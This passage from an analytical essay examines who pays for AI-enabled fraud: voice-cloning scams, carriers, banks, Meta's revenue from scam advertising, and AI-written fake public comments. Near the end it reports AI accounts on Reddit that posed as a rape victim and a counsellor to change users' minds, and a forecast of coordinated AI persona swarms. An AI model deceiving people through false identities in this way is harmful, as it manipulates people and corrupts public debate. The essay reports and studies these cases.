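Law students at UCLA have since run a second test of Speechify's product. They prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the federation filed with the FTC and state attorneys general in July. The complaint alleges that Speechify now asks customers to read a script aloud but never checks that they have read it, and that customers can skip the step by uploading a recording. The students also had the product read out a plea from a grandchild in police custody who needed $5,000 for bail, and nothing blocked it. The federation is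 campaigning for an investigation, so this is one side of the case, though anyone with an account could repeat the test. If the allegations are right, the consent check Speechify has added since 2025 does little to prevent people from cloning a voice without permission.

### Why do honest customers stay?

A podcaster who uses a voice-cloning service to clone her own voice loses nothing when another subscriber uses it to defraud a pensioner. She probably never hears about the scam, whereas a consent check would take her a minute.

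Suppose a service has 100,000 subscribers paying $19 a month, the lowest price Speechify charges for voice cloning. A consent check drives away 1 per cent of them, which costs the company $228,000 a year, but it also prevents 100 scams of $9,000 each, which saves strangers $900,000. Although the check saves about four times what it costs, the company will refuse to add it unless it bears at least a quarter of the harm from the scams.

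If the 100 fraudsters each paid for one month, they brought in only $1,900. A cloning company therefore has little reason to want their business, unlike a platform that sells advertising to scammers and earns more as they spend more. The cloning company's financial motive for leaving out the check is to keep sign-up easy for honest customers.

Voice cloning is an awkward case for the theory of concentrated beneficiaries, because the fraudster takes most of the money but can't openly lobby Congress to protect it. The companies that could lobby benefit less directly, by avoiding a cost that they would have to impose on everybody.

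Descript's consent check shows that a company can afford to have one. Descript sells editing software, and many of its customers want to repair recordings of their own speech, so asking for their consent probably drives few of them away. A service that people use to copy other people's voices, with or without permission, would lose more customers.

### What can one careful company achieve?

Even if every commercial service adopted Descript's check, a fraudster could still download free cloning software and run it on his own computer. He would have no account to close, and he could delete any code that added a watermark. Claburn reported in The Register that the Consumer Reports study's author acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters. In September 2025, security researchers quoted in Hassan's letter found that even people with limited money and technical skill could get real-time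 cloning tools.

A safeguard at one company helps only to the extent that it makes fraud harder. If switching to free software takes an afternoon, a consent check delays a determined gang by an afternoon. It may stop less skilled fraudsters altogether, but nobody has measured how many fraudsters are of each kind. The free software is a reason to doubt that one company's check would reduce total losses. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out the check when the company's own product will read out a ransom demand in a stranger's voice for $19.

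Carriers and banks don't have this difficulty. A fraudster has to reach the grandfather and collect his money whichever program made the voice.

### The carriers at each end of the call

The carrier that first accepts a scam call has the fraudster as its customer. Suppose it earns half a cent a minute and a gang makes 200,000 one-minute calls a month, which brings in $1,000. Checking the gang's identity might cost $50, but if the check exposes the gang, the carrier also loses that $1,000 a month. A small carrier that sells cheap internet calling may therefore earn more by not checking its customers.

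The grandfather's own carrier has a better reason to act, because scam calls annoy its subscribers. In Gallup's survey, 41 per cent of adults said somebody tried to scam them at least once a day by phone, email or some other channel. A carrier can advertise call blocking to these people, but they gain little by switching if every network lets the same calls through. The carrier also can't easily tell a fraudster's call from a real one, since the cloned voice sounds like the granddaughter's.

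Government officials have therefore focused on the carriers that let the calls in. NAAG's *State Attorney General, Federal Agency and Other Consumer Protection News* (2023) describes a campaign by the FTC and 51 attorneys general that targeted internet-telephone companies for helping illegal robocalls, many of them from overseas. Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026) reports that fifty attorneys general considered the existing rules insufficient and supported a federal proposal to make originating carriers identify and monitor their customers. Officials would have had less reason to keep up this pressure if careless carriers had been losing business over scam calls.

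The best-known penalties for voice cloning were for calls that discouraged voting, rather than calls that stole money. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician to make the recording with ElevenLabs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the consultant $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025.

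At half a cent each, even 20,000 calls would have earned a carrier only $100. A $1 million penalty therefore makes carelessness unprofitable if the chance of having to pay it is more than 1 in 10,000. But these calls impersonated a president during an election, and many people could supply a recording. Within days, the voice-security company Pindrop published its finding on which software made the voice. The grandfather, by contrast, has only his memory of a short conversation to offer as evidence.

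The Consumer Federation of America says that in 2026 its testers got Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and repeat the same message. The earlier fines fell on the caller and the carrier, so cloning services had only an indirect reason to change. The FCC banned AI-generated robocalls after the Biden case, but the ban is unlikely to deter a fraudster abroad who is already committing a more serious crime.

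### When does a bank have reason to intervene?

Banks deal directly with victims and can sometimes stop a payment. Victims told Gallup they had reported 55 per cent of scams to a bank, far more than to any public authority. They recovered nothing in 66 per cent of cases. Banks have some reason to protect customers, who may close their accounts after losing their savings, but the reason is much stronger where the law makes banks repay such losses.

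Having tellers question customers about unusual withdrawals costs a bank money. Suppose one such withdrawal in 500 is a scam, and questioning each customer takes $10 of staff time. The bank then spends $5,000 to find one scam. If only half of the victims believe the teller, it spends $10,000 for each scam it prevents, which is more than the grandfather lost. If the bank could narrow its questions to a group in which one withdrawal in 100 was a scam, it would spend only $2,000 for each one it prevented.

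Banks have a more direct interest when the cloned voice deceives the bank itself. Hassan's letter cites clones that got past banks' voice-identification systems, and a 2020 case in which a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after a call in a client's cloned voice. The bank or a corporate client with lawyers then bears the loss. If the hypothesis about customers and strangers is right, banks should have replaced voice identification before they improved their warnings to grandparents. Comparing their spending on the two would be a good test.

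Fraudsters can also avoid the bank's questions about where a payment is going by asking for cash, gold or cryptocurrency. The FBI counted about 725 complaints of scams in which couriers collected gold, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 each. Most of these scams begin with someone posing as an official or computer technician, not as a grandchild. Cryptocurrency kiosks, which turn banknotes into digital money, featured in 13,460 complaints with losses of $389 million, and people aged 60 or over lost two-thirds of that money. A kiosk operator charging 15 per cent would earn $1,350 from the grandfather's $9,000, more than any other lawful business he might deal with.

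### The six tests

| Test | Result for cloned-voice scams |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer share | Near zero for cloning services and originating carriers; high for the victim's own bank and carrier |
| 2. Notice and trace | Victims usually notice, but can seldom trace the voice to a product |
| 3. Customer response | No sign that cloning customers leave, or pay more, over fraud against strangers |
| 4. Voluntary fix | Partial: Descript's consent check, ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices |
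| 5. Legal price | Not yet testable |
| 6. Harm per use | Unknown |

The first three results fit the hypothesis well for cloning services. The fourth fits less well, because some companies built safeguards even though no federal law required them to check a speaker's consent. Reputable companies have brands and corporate clients to protect, and the Biden calls embarrassed ElevenLabs. The companies that built safeguards may also have been trying to prevent regulation.

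Scattered victims have found some help from an existing organisation. In August 2025, Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* announced a petition asking the FTC to investigate voice-cloning companies. Consumer Reports has six million members, many of whom presumably joined for its product ratings, so it did not have to organise fraud victims from scratch. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the petition imposes no financial penalty on companies for careless cloning.

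The penalties for the Biden robocalls are poorly suited to the fifth test, because they covered one set of calls and the FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately in 2023 or 2024. The proposed identity checks for carriers would suit it better if they take effect, particularly if some carriers have to comply before others.

The sixth test requires both the number of voices people clone and the number of scams. Hassan asked the companies how many customers had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of those attempts they caught before the clone was made. Truthful answers would show how often each company's checks work on the attempts it knows about, but would omit fraudsters who ticked the consent box and went unnoticed.

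## What do Meta's internal documents show about income from scam advertising?

Unlike voice-cloning services, advertising platforms can earn large sums from fraudsters. The best evidence of the amounts comes from internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters drew on four years of these documents for a series of articles published in November and December 2025. The articles were part of the work that won the pair a Pulitzer Prize. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of how the company fights fraud.

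### What AI adds

Fraudsters use AI to fabricate endorsements. In 2025, they ran Instagram advertisements with AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen that led to fraudulent WhatsApp groups, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025).

Meta's AI can also help scammers write advertisements. In November 2025 Horwitz bought advertisements that asked people if they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week, a kind of promise that Meta bans. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered him ten variants, with AI-generated people and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them, but his original version still reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries. Meta's automated targeting also tends to show more scams to people who click on one, because it treats a click as a sign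 of interest.

Meta's income figures cover scams of every kind, so they don't show how much of the money depends on AI. Much of the fraud doesn't need it. Police in Singapore sent Meta examples that included fake concert tickets and designer clothes at 80 per cent off. In Taiwan, 45 per cent of the scam advertisements taken down in the second quarter of 2025 used photographs of prominent business figures, which scammers can copy without AI (Taipei Times, 2025).

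### What Meta earned and what it expected to pay

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16 billion, or 10.1% of revenue | Projected income in 2024 from scams, illegal gambling and other banned advertising |
| $7 billion a year | Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure |
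| Up to $1 billion | Expected fines over scam advertising |
| $135 million in six months | Revenue that the team vetting suspect advertisers could cost the company |

Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found a lower figure, but did not give it. Meta also told Platformer, for *Meta has a scam problem*, that the share was below 10 per cent, but gave no exact figure. When reporters asked again in March 2026, a Meta official called the 10 per cent figure "misleading" and again gave no alternative, according to The Record.

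Even if the figure in the first row is much too high, the figure in the third is enough to explain Meta's reasoning. At $7 billion a year, Meta would earn $1 billion from the legally riskier advertisements in about 52 days. Its staff made a similar comparison in November 2024, writing that this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". They added that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

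Meta's staff also regarded some fines as certain, so part of the $1 billion may have worked like a flat levy, with no effect on how careful Meta was. The company's filings suggest another reason for weak prevention, since they warn investors that Meta's efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue".

The $135 million limit came from a rule that the vetting team could not take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025. Stone said the percentage came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Uren (2025) remarked in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* that a company willing to give up only $135 million to tackle a $16 billion problem still has a $16 billion problem. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $135 million covers six months and the $16 billion covers a year. Removing a scam advertisement also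 frees its place for another advertiser. If the next bidder pays 80 per cent as much, Meta loses 20 cents on each dollar of scam advertising it removes, so it could remove $675 million of it before losing $135 million. That is still less than a tenth of six months' income from banned advertising, and revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake also counted towards the limit.

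Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027.

### Charging likely fraudsters more

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems rated the advertiser at least 95 per cent likely to be committing fraud. If banning were the only option, this threshold would make sense for a company that considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business. Among 100 advertisers rated 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them automatically.

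In 2024, Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more in the auctions where advertisers compete for space, a policy it called "penalty bids". For example, if a penalty raised the price of a slot from $10 to $15, suspected fraudsters might buy 600 slots instead of 1,000. Users would see 40 per cent fewer of their advertisements, but Meta's income from them would fall by only 10 per cent, from $10,000 to $9,000, and it could sell the other 400 slots to someone else.

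Uren thinks the penalty-bid policy is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky advertisements as to stop fraudsters from placing them. Stone said that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Even if the penalties reduced the harm, they let Meta keep taking money from advertisers it believed were probably criminals, and the victims received none of the penalty.

Meta also tolerated more violations from big spenders. Its staff wrote that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and more than half of its advertisements broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company higher prices, and says it later cut ties. Reuters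 looked for the company's headquarters and found that the registered address did not exist.

### Which victims did Meta protect first?

In 2022 Meta classed scam advertising as a "low severity" problem that gave people a bad "user experience". It told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue.

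This is what the hypothesis about concentrated and scattered victims predicts. A large brand can spend its advertising budget elsewhere, and a celebrity brings an audience. Someone who loses her savings to a fake investment is also a Facebook user, but Meta would hardly notice if she left.

In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these reports. The staff hoped to bring this down to 75 per cent. In one case, a hacker took over the account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. By the time it acted, a former colleague of hers had lost C$40,000, and at least four other people she knew from the military had also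 lost money.

The hacker in that case bought no advertising, so Meta cannot have neglected the case to protect revenue it earned from him. Reviewing reports costs money whether or not a scam earns Meta any. Meta had also told safety staff to limit their use of its computers while it spent heavily on AI and virtual reality.

Famous victims did not always get help either. By 2023 Meta had laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. In April 2025 its staff found $250,000 of scam advertising from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted that "current policies would not flag this account". Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons and had greatly expanded its anti-scam staff in recent years.

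Stone also argued that Meta has commercial reasons to fight scams, because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, told Lazarus that when people stop trusting advertisements, every advertiser gets less for its money. This pressure is probably real, but it has not been strong enough to hurt Meta's growth. Its revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025. Most of that growth came before the Reuters articles, when legitimate advertisers knew much less about the fraud.

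### A crackdown that worked and then stopped

In 2024 Meta earned over $18 billion from Chinese advertisers, and calculated that 19 per cent of this revenue came from scams and other banned advertising. A specialist team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. This is evidence against the idea that Meta tolerated scams because they were too hard to detect.

Meta then asked the team to pause, after what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). It later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

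In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertising in a month, mostly through favoured Chinese agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

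### Why did Meta comply in Taiwan?

Regulators most often want platforms to verify every advertiser's identity before running its advertisements. Google announced in 2020 that it would phase in verification, and says it has now verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers. Meta's staff thought they could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue ($7.9 billion at the 2024 level). Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more powerful tools.

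Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded that Meta verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement.

Meta's staff estimated that about $342 million of Meta's yearly advertising business in Taiwan broke its rules. Fines of $180,000 each for 1,900 advertisements would have equaled that income. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

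This comes close to the test of whether a harm falls sharply only when the legal penalty for it rises. Meta could have verified advertisers in Taiwan earlier, and did so when the expected penalty became larger than the gain. Horwitz's experiment is a small independent check. Meta's system let him aim his dubious advertisements at the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but not at Taiwan or Singapore, which also requires verification.

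Meta has paid little in fines since. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. In August 2026 Taiwan imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each, one of them over the disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake images of people, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99 per cent of reported links within the required 24 hours. Opposition legislators complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. Small totals do not prove that the law is weak, since regulators seldom need to impose fines when the threat of them works. But the law will deter Meta much less if the company comes to expect the average fine rather than the maximum.

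### Did scam advertising fall by 96 per cent or 29 per cent?

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that its stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent and those using impersonation by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by at most 29 per cent.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' choice of starting point can explain only a little of the difference. In a later update, the ministry compared the worst week of 2024, when it detected 77,484 high-risk financial and investment advertisements, with an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the fall, but if an ordinary week in 2024 had half as many of these advertisements as the worst one, the fall would still be 99 per cent.

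A more important difference is that Meta measured the effect of verification alone, while Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements and opened a portal where the public could report them. In June 2025 the ministry credited AI with reducing fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week to under 1,000, according to a separate Taipei Times report (2025). If verification removed 29 per cent of investment scams, the other measures would have had to remove about 94 per cent of the rest to reach the ministry's total. Meta's figure also describes an immediate effect on scam advertisements in general, while the ministry tracked two types for much longer.

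The ministry can count only the ads its scans find, and fraudsters may have learned to avoid the words and faces it searches for. They are still trying to advertise. Meta says it removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026 (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*). That is about 110,000 a week, while the ministry was detecting about a thousand a week in June. Meta may have caught many of them before anyone saw them, so the two figures could both be right.

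### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Suppose a fraudster spends $10,000 equally across five countries. If Meta blocks him in one, his spending in each of the other four rises from $2,000 to $2,500, and Meta still collects $10,000.

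In March 2025, Meta's staff wrote that the revenue from blocked advertisements had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. In a briefing prepared for Zuckerberg, they warned that regulators in those countries might crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw it.

Displacement also makes the rule's effect harder to measure by comparing Taiwan with other countries. If scams fall by 30 in Taiwan and rise by 30 in the comparison countries, the rule will look more effective than it was, although the total has not changed. Taiwan has only 23 million people, so the effect on any one large country was probably small. If a much bigger market required verification, scammers would have fewer other places to advertise.

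### The playbook for delay

Meta's staff had a "general global playbook" for countries that were considering compulsory advertiser verification. Under this plan, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme about a year before the expected rule and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it would require verification only from "new and risky" advertisers. If the regulator still insisted on verifying all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

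One of the playbook's tactics came from Japan, where officials in 2024 were angry about scams that included AI-made celebrity endorsements. The officials checked Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and names people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wanted the scams to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, the searches turned up no scams for four days in a row. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification.

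Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about those advertisements. But if 10,000 scam advertisements are running and officials find 500 of them by searching, deleting those 500 reduces the total by only 5 per cent, while making it look to the officials as if the problem has gone.

Meta staff helped Hong Kong's financial regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter in 2025. A Meta lobbyist wrote that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have required verification of financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. Google also signed the charter, and the lobbyist described the two companies as presenting a "united front", though Google said it had joined of its own accord. The regulators said verification was one of many ways to protect investors, and that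 they had no power to require it from platforms.

Meta's announcements in other countries fit the playbook, though they could also reflect a sensible focus on the riskiest advertisers. In India, Meta introduced verification for securities and investment advertisements (Meta, 2025). In Thailand, verification covered only advertisers who met Meta's risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025). Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

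### What has changed in 2026?

In March, Meta (2026) moved closer to what regulators wanted by promising that verified advertisers would bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But 10 per cent of Meta's revenue is now more than $20 billion, which exceeds the disputed $16 billion estimate for all banned advertising in 2024. The promise will therefore protect users only if Meta can distinguish low-risk businesses from fraudsters posing as them.

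Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) also reports that the company removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. This total would rise if Meta's filters improved, but also if fraudsters made more attempts. User reports of scam advertisements, which Stone says fell by 58 per cent in 18 months, are a closer measure of harm, though people may also have stopped reporting scams because Meta ignored their reports.

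In February, four members of the US Congress wrote to Meta with questions about scams, citing Reuters (Amo, Shreve and colleagues, 2026). In August, Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta 250 million euros, or about $291 million, according to Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026). If Meta's legally riskier scam advertisements still bring in $7 billion a year, it would earn that amount from them in about 15 days.

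On 3 December, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU, and Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-made impersonations of public figures. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, acted for the scattered victims by supplying evidence and asking the Commission to speed up its investigation, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

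According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and can reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion, or 12 times the largest amount its staff had expected to pay.

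## Who is harmed by astroturfing, and would they notice?

An astroturfing campaign fakes public support to persuade an official, a legislator or a shopper, using either invented senders or real people who never agreed to take part. People who lose money to a scam advertisement usually find out, but astroturfing can succeed without its victims ever learning of it.

| Who loses | What they lose | How they might find out |
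|---|---|---|
| People whose names the campaign used | Control over what they appear to believe | An official or reporter contacts them |
| The official | An accurate picture of public opinion | Checking a sample of senders |
| People who wrote real comments | Influence | Hardly ever |
| Everyone the decision affects | Possibly a better decision | An investigation, usually years later |

The loss in the last row is the largest and the hardest to establish. A fake campaign harms the public only if the decision would have been better without it, and exposing the fakes doesn't show whether that is true.

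### What did fake comments cost before AI?

In the best-documented case, the FCC asked in 2017 for comments on repealing net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law&Crime.

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
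|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, a group backed by AT&T, Comcast and Charter, ran the industry campaign. It wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, as Fierce Network reported. The group spent $4.2 million, according to WNKY's *NY AG*, or about 49 cents a comment. It also produced half a million fake letters to Congress.

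Broadband for America's lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect contact details by offering prizes and gift cards, to persuade people to join the campaign. Instead, they attached comments to names and addresses that people had given them for other purposes, and one allegedly used names stolen in a data breach, according to MediaPost. In 2021, Fluent settled for $3.7 million, React2Media for $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence for $150,000. Three more lead generators paid a total of $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

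The suppliers paid about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign, though some of them had also faked comments for other clients. The sponsors paid no penalty. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that investigators had no evidence that the sponsors had "direct knowledge of fraud", and James did not find that they had broken New York law. This gives sponsors a reason not to check whether their supporters are real. A company that checks may lose most of them and become liable for any fakes it keeps, while one that doesn't check gets the comments for 49 cents each and leaves the suppliers to pay the fine.

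The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Slightly more of them opposed repeal than supported it, and the FCC voted three to two for repeal anyway. Outsiders misjudged the fraud for years. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* relied on earlier text analysis that counted about 17 million comments for repeal and 5 million against. The second figure can't be right if 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal, as James's investigators later found. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that the investigators still had not found who sent the 1.6 million.

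### Which costs does AI remove?

The fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 were repetitive. A typical program built a sentence from eight parts, each with three interchangeable wordings, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Anyone who compared the comments could see the pattern. Of all the comments the FCC received, 6 per cent were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent.

A language model can write every comment from scratch, so this clue disappears. In October 2019, Max Weiss tested whether a US government website would detect such comments. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained it further on old public comments, and had a program submit the results to a consultation on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. He stopped after four days, when his 1,001 comments made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 received, and then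 withdrew them. He also asked 108 people recruited online to judge whether each of a selection of comments was written by a human or a machine. Although they had practised on easier examples, they classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Weiss showed that the website accepted the comments and that ordinary readers couldn't tell they were fake. He didn't test whether the officials who would have read them could tell, or whether the comments would have changed the decision.

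The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came closer to testing officials in 2020. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, wrote new letters modelled on them. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. The legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The rates were practically the same on guns and health, and differed most on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, by about 4 percentage points.

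The small gap matters because AI letters are much cheaper. If a letter costs $5 to write by hand and one cent to generate, each reply costs a campaign about $29 with human writers and less than 7 cents with AI. But a reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering. An assistant may have written the reply, and nobody measured whether any legislator voted differently. Some of the AI letters also contained mistakes that revealed they were generated, including one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Both experiments used models that are now very old, so current models should make fewer such mistakes.

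Astroturfers who use AI to write comments still need names to sign them with. If a regulator asks for names and addresses, astroturfers must either collect or steal real people's details or invent details that a check could expose. In the FCC case, the misuse of names led to penalties, which better writing software would not have prevented.

On social media a sender needs only an account, and AI can also keep up a conversation. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and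 that users never voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments. They dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected to an experiment on people who hadn't consented. Users of this forum ask to be persuaded, so the effect on someone scrolling through a feed could be much smaller.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., Science, 2026) warns that one operator could soon run many AI personas, each with a memory and a consistent identity, that join online communities and together create the impression of a consensus. The paper is a reasoned forecast and does not document any election or decision that a swarm has changed.

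### Did 20,000 emails change a vote in California?

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to discourage gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid fees on gas appliances and faced rising targets for electric ones. The district usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and its board rejected the rules seven to five.

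Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, which called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he has not said who paid for the campaign. It is not established that the comments were AI-generated or that they swayed the decision, although the headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, claims both.

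The first claim is that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages, but Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's chief executive later denied using them in this campaign. The district never reached a firm conclusion about the claim.

Nobody knows how many of the emails were fake, either. The district's staff wrote to 172 of the apparent senders. Five replied: two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and they weren't random, because people who replied may differ from the 167 who didn't. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of only 4 per cent would have produced 20,000 messages, which is believable for a list of people who have supported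 campaigns before. But several messages in different people's names came from one CiviClick address, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that they made "a massive difference", though he has services to sell. The board also heard from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about the cost of new appliances. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so a modest influence could have been enough, but no one has shown that the emails changed even one vote.

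If they did, the victims are very widely scattered. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053, or roughly $55 a year for each resident, before subtracting what the rules would have cost them. No one can know whether they are among the 2,500, and a resident who develops asthma in 2035 will not trace it to an email campaign ten years earlier.

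Other cases came to light because somebody contacted the supposed senders. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents named as senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names against air-quality rules. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes that campaign to an association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it is not a neutral source. Its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 officials had asked for an investigation of the Southern California emails.

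### When do intermediaries police fakery?

Markets can correct fake reviews more easily than fake comments in a public consultation, because the buyer eventually receives the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon sellers who bought reviews through private Facebook groups. Their ratings rose briefly, and the fake reviews had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for new products, which suggests that disappointed customers were warning others. Residents who lose out in a consultation have no similar way to notice the harm, because they never see the decision that would have been made without the fake comments.

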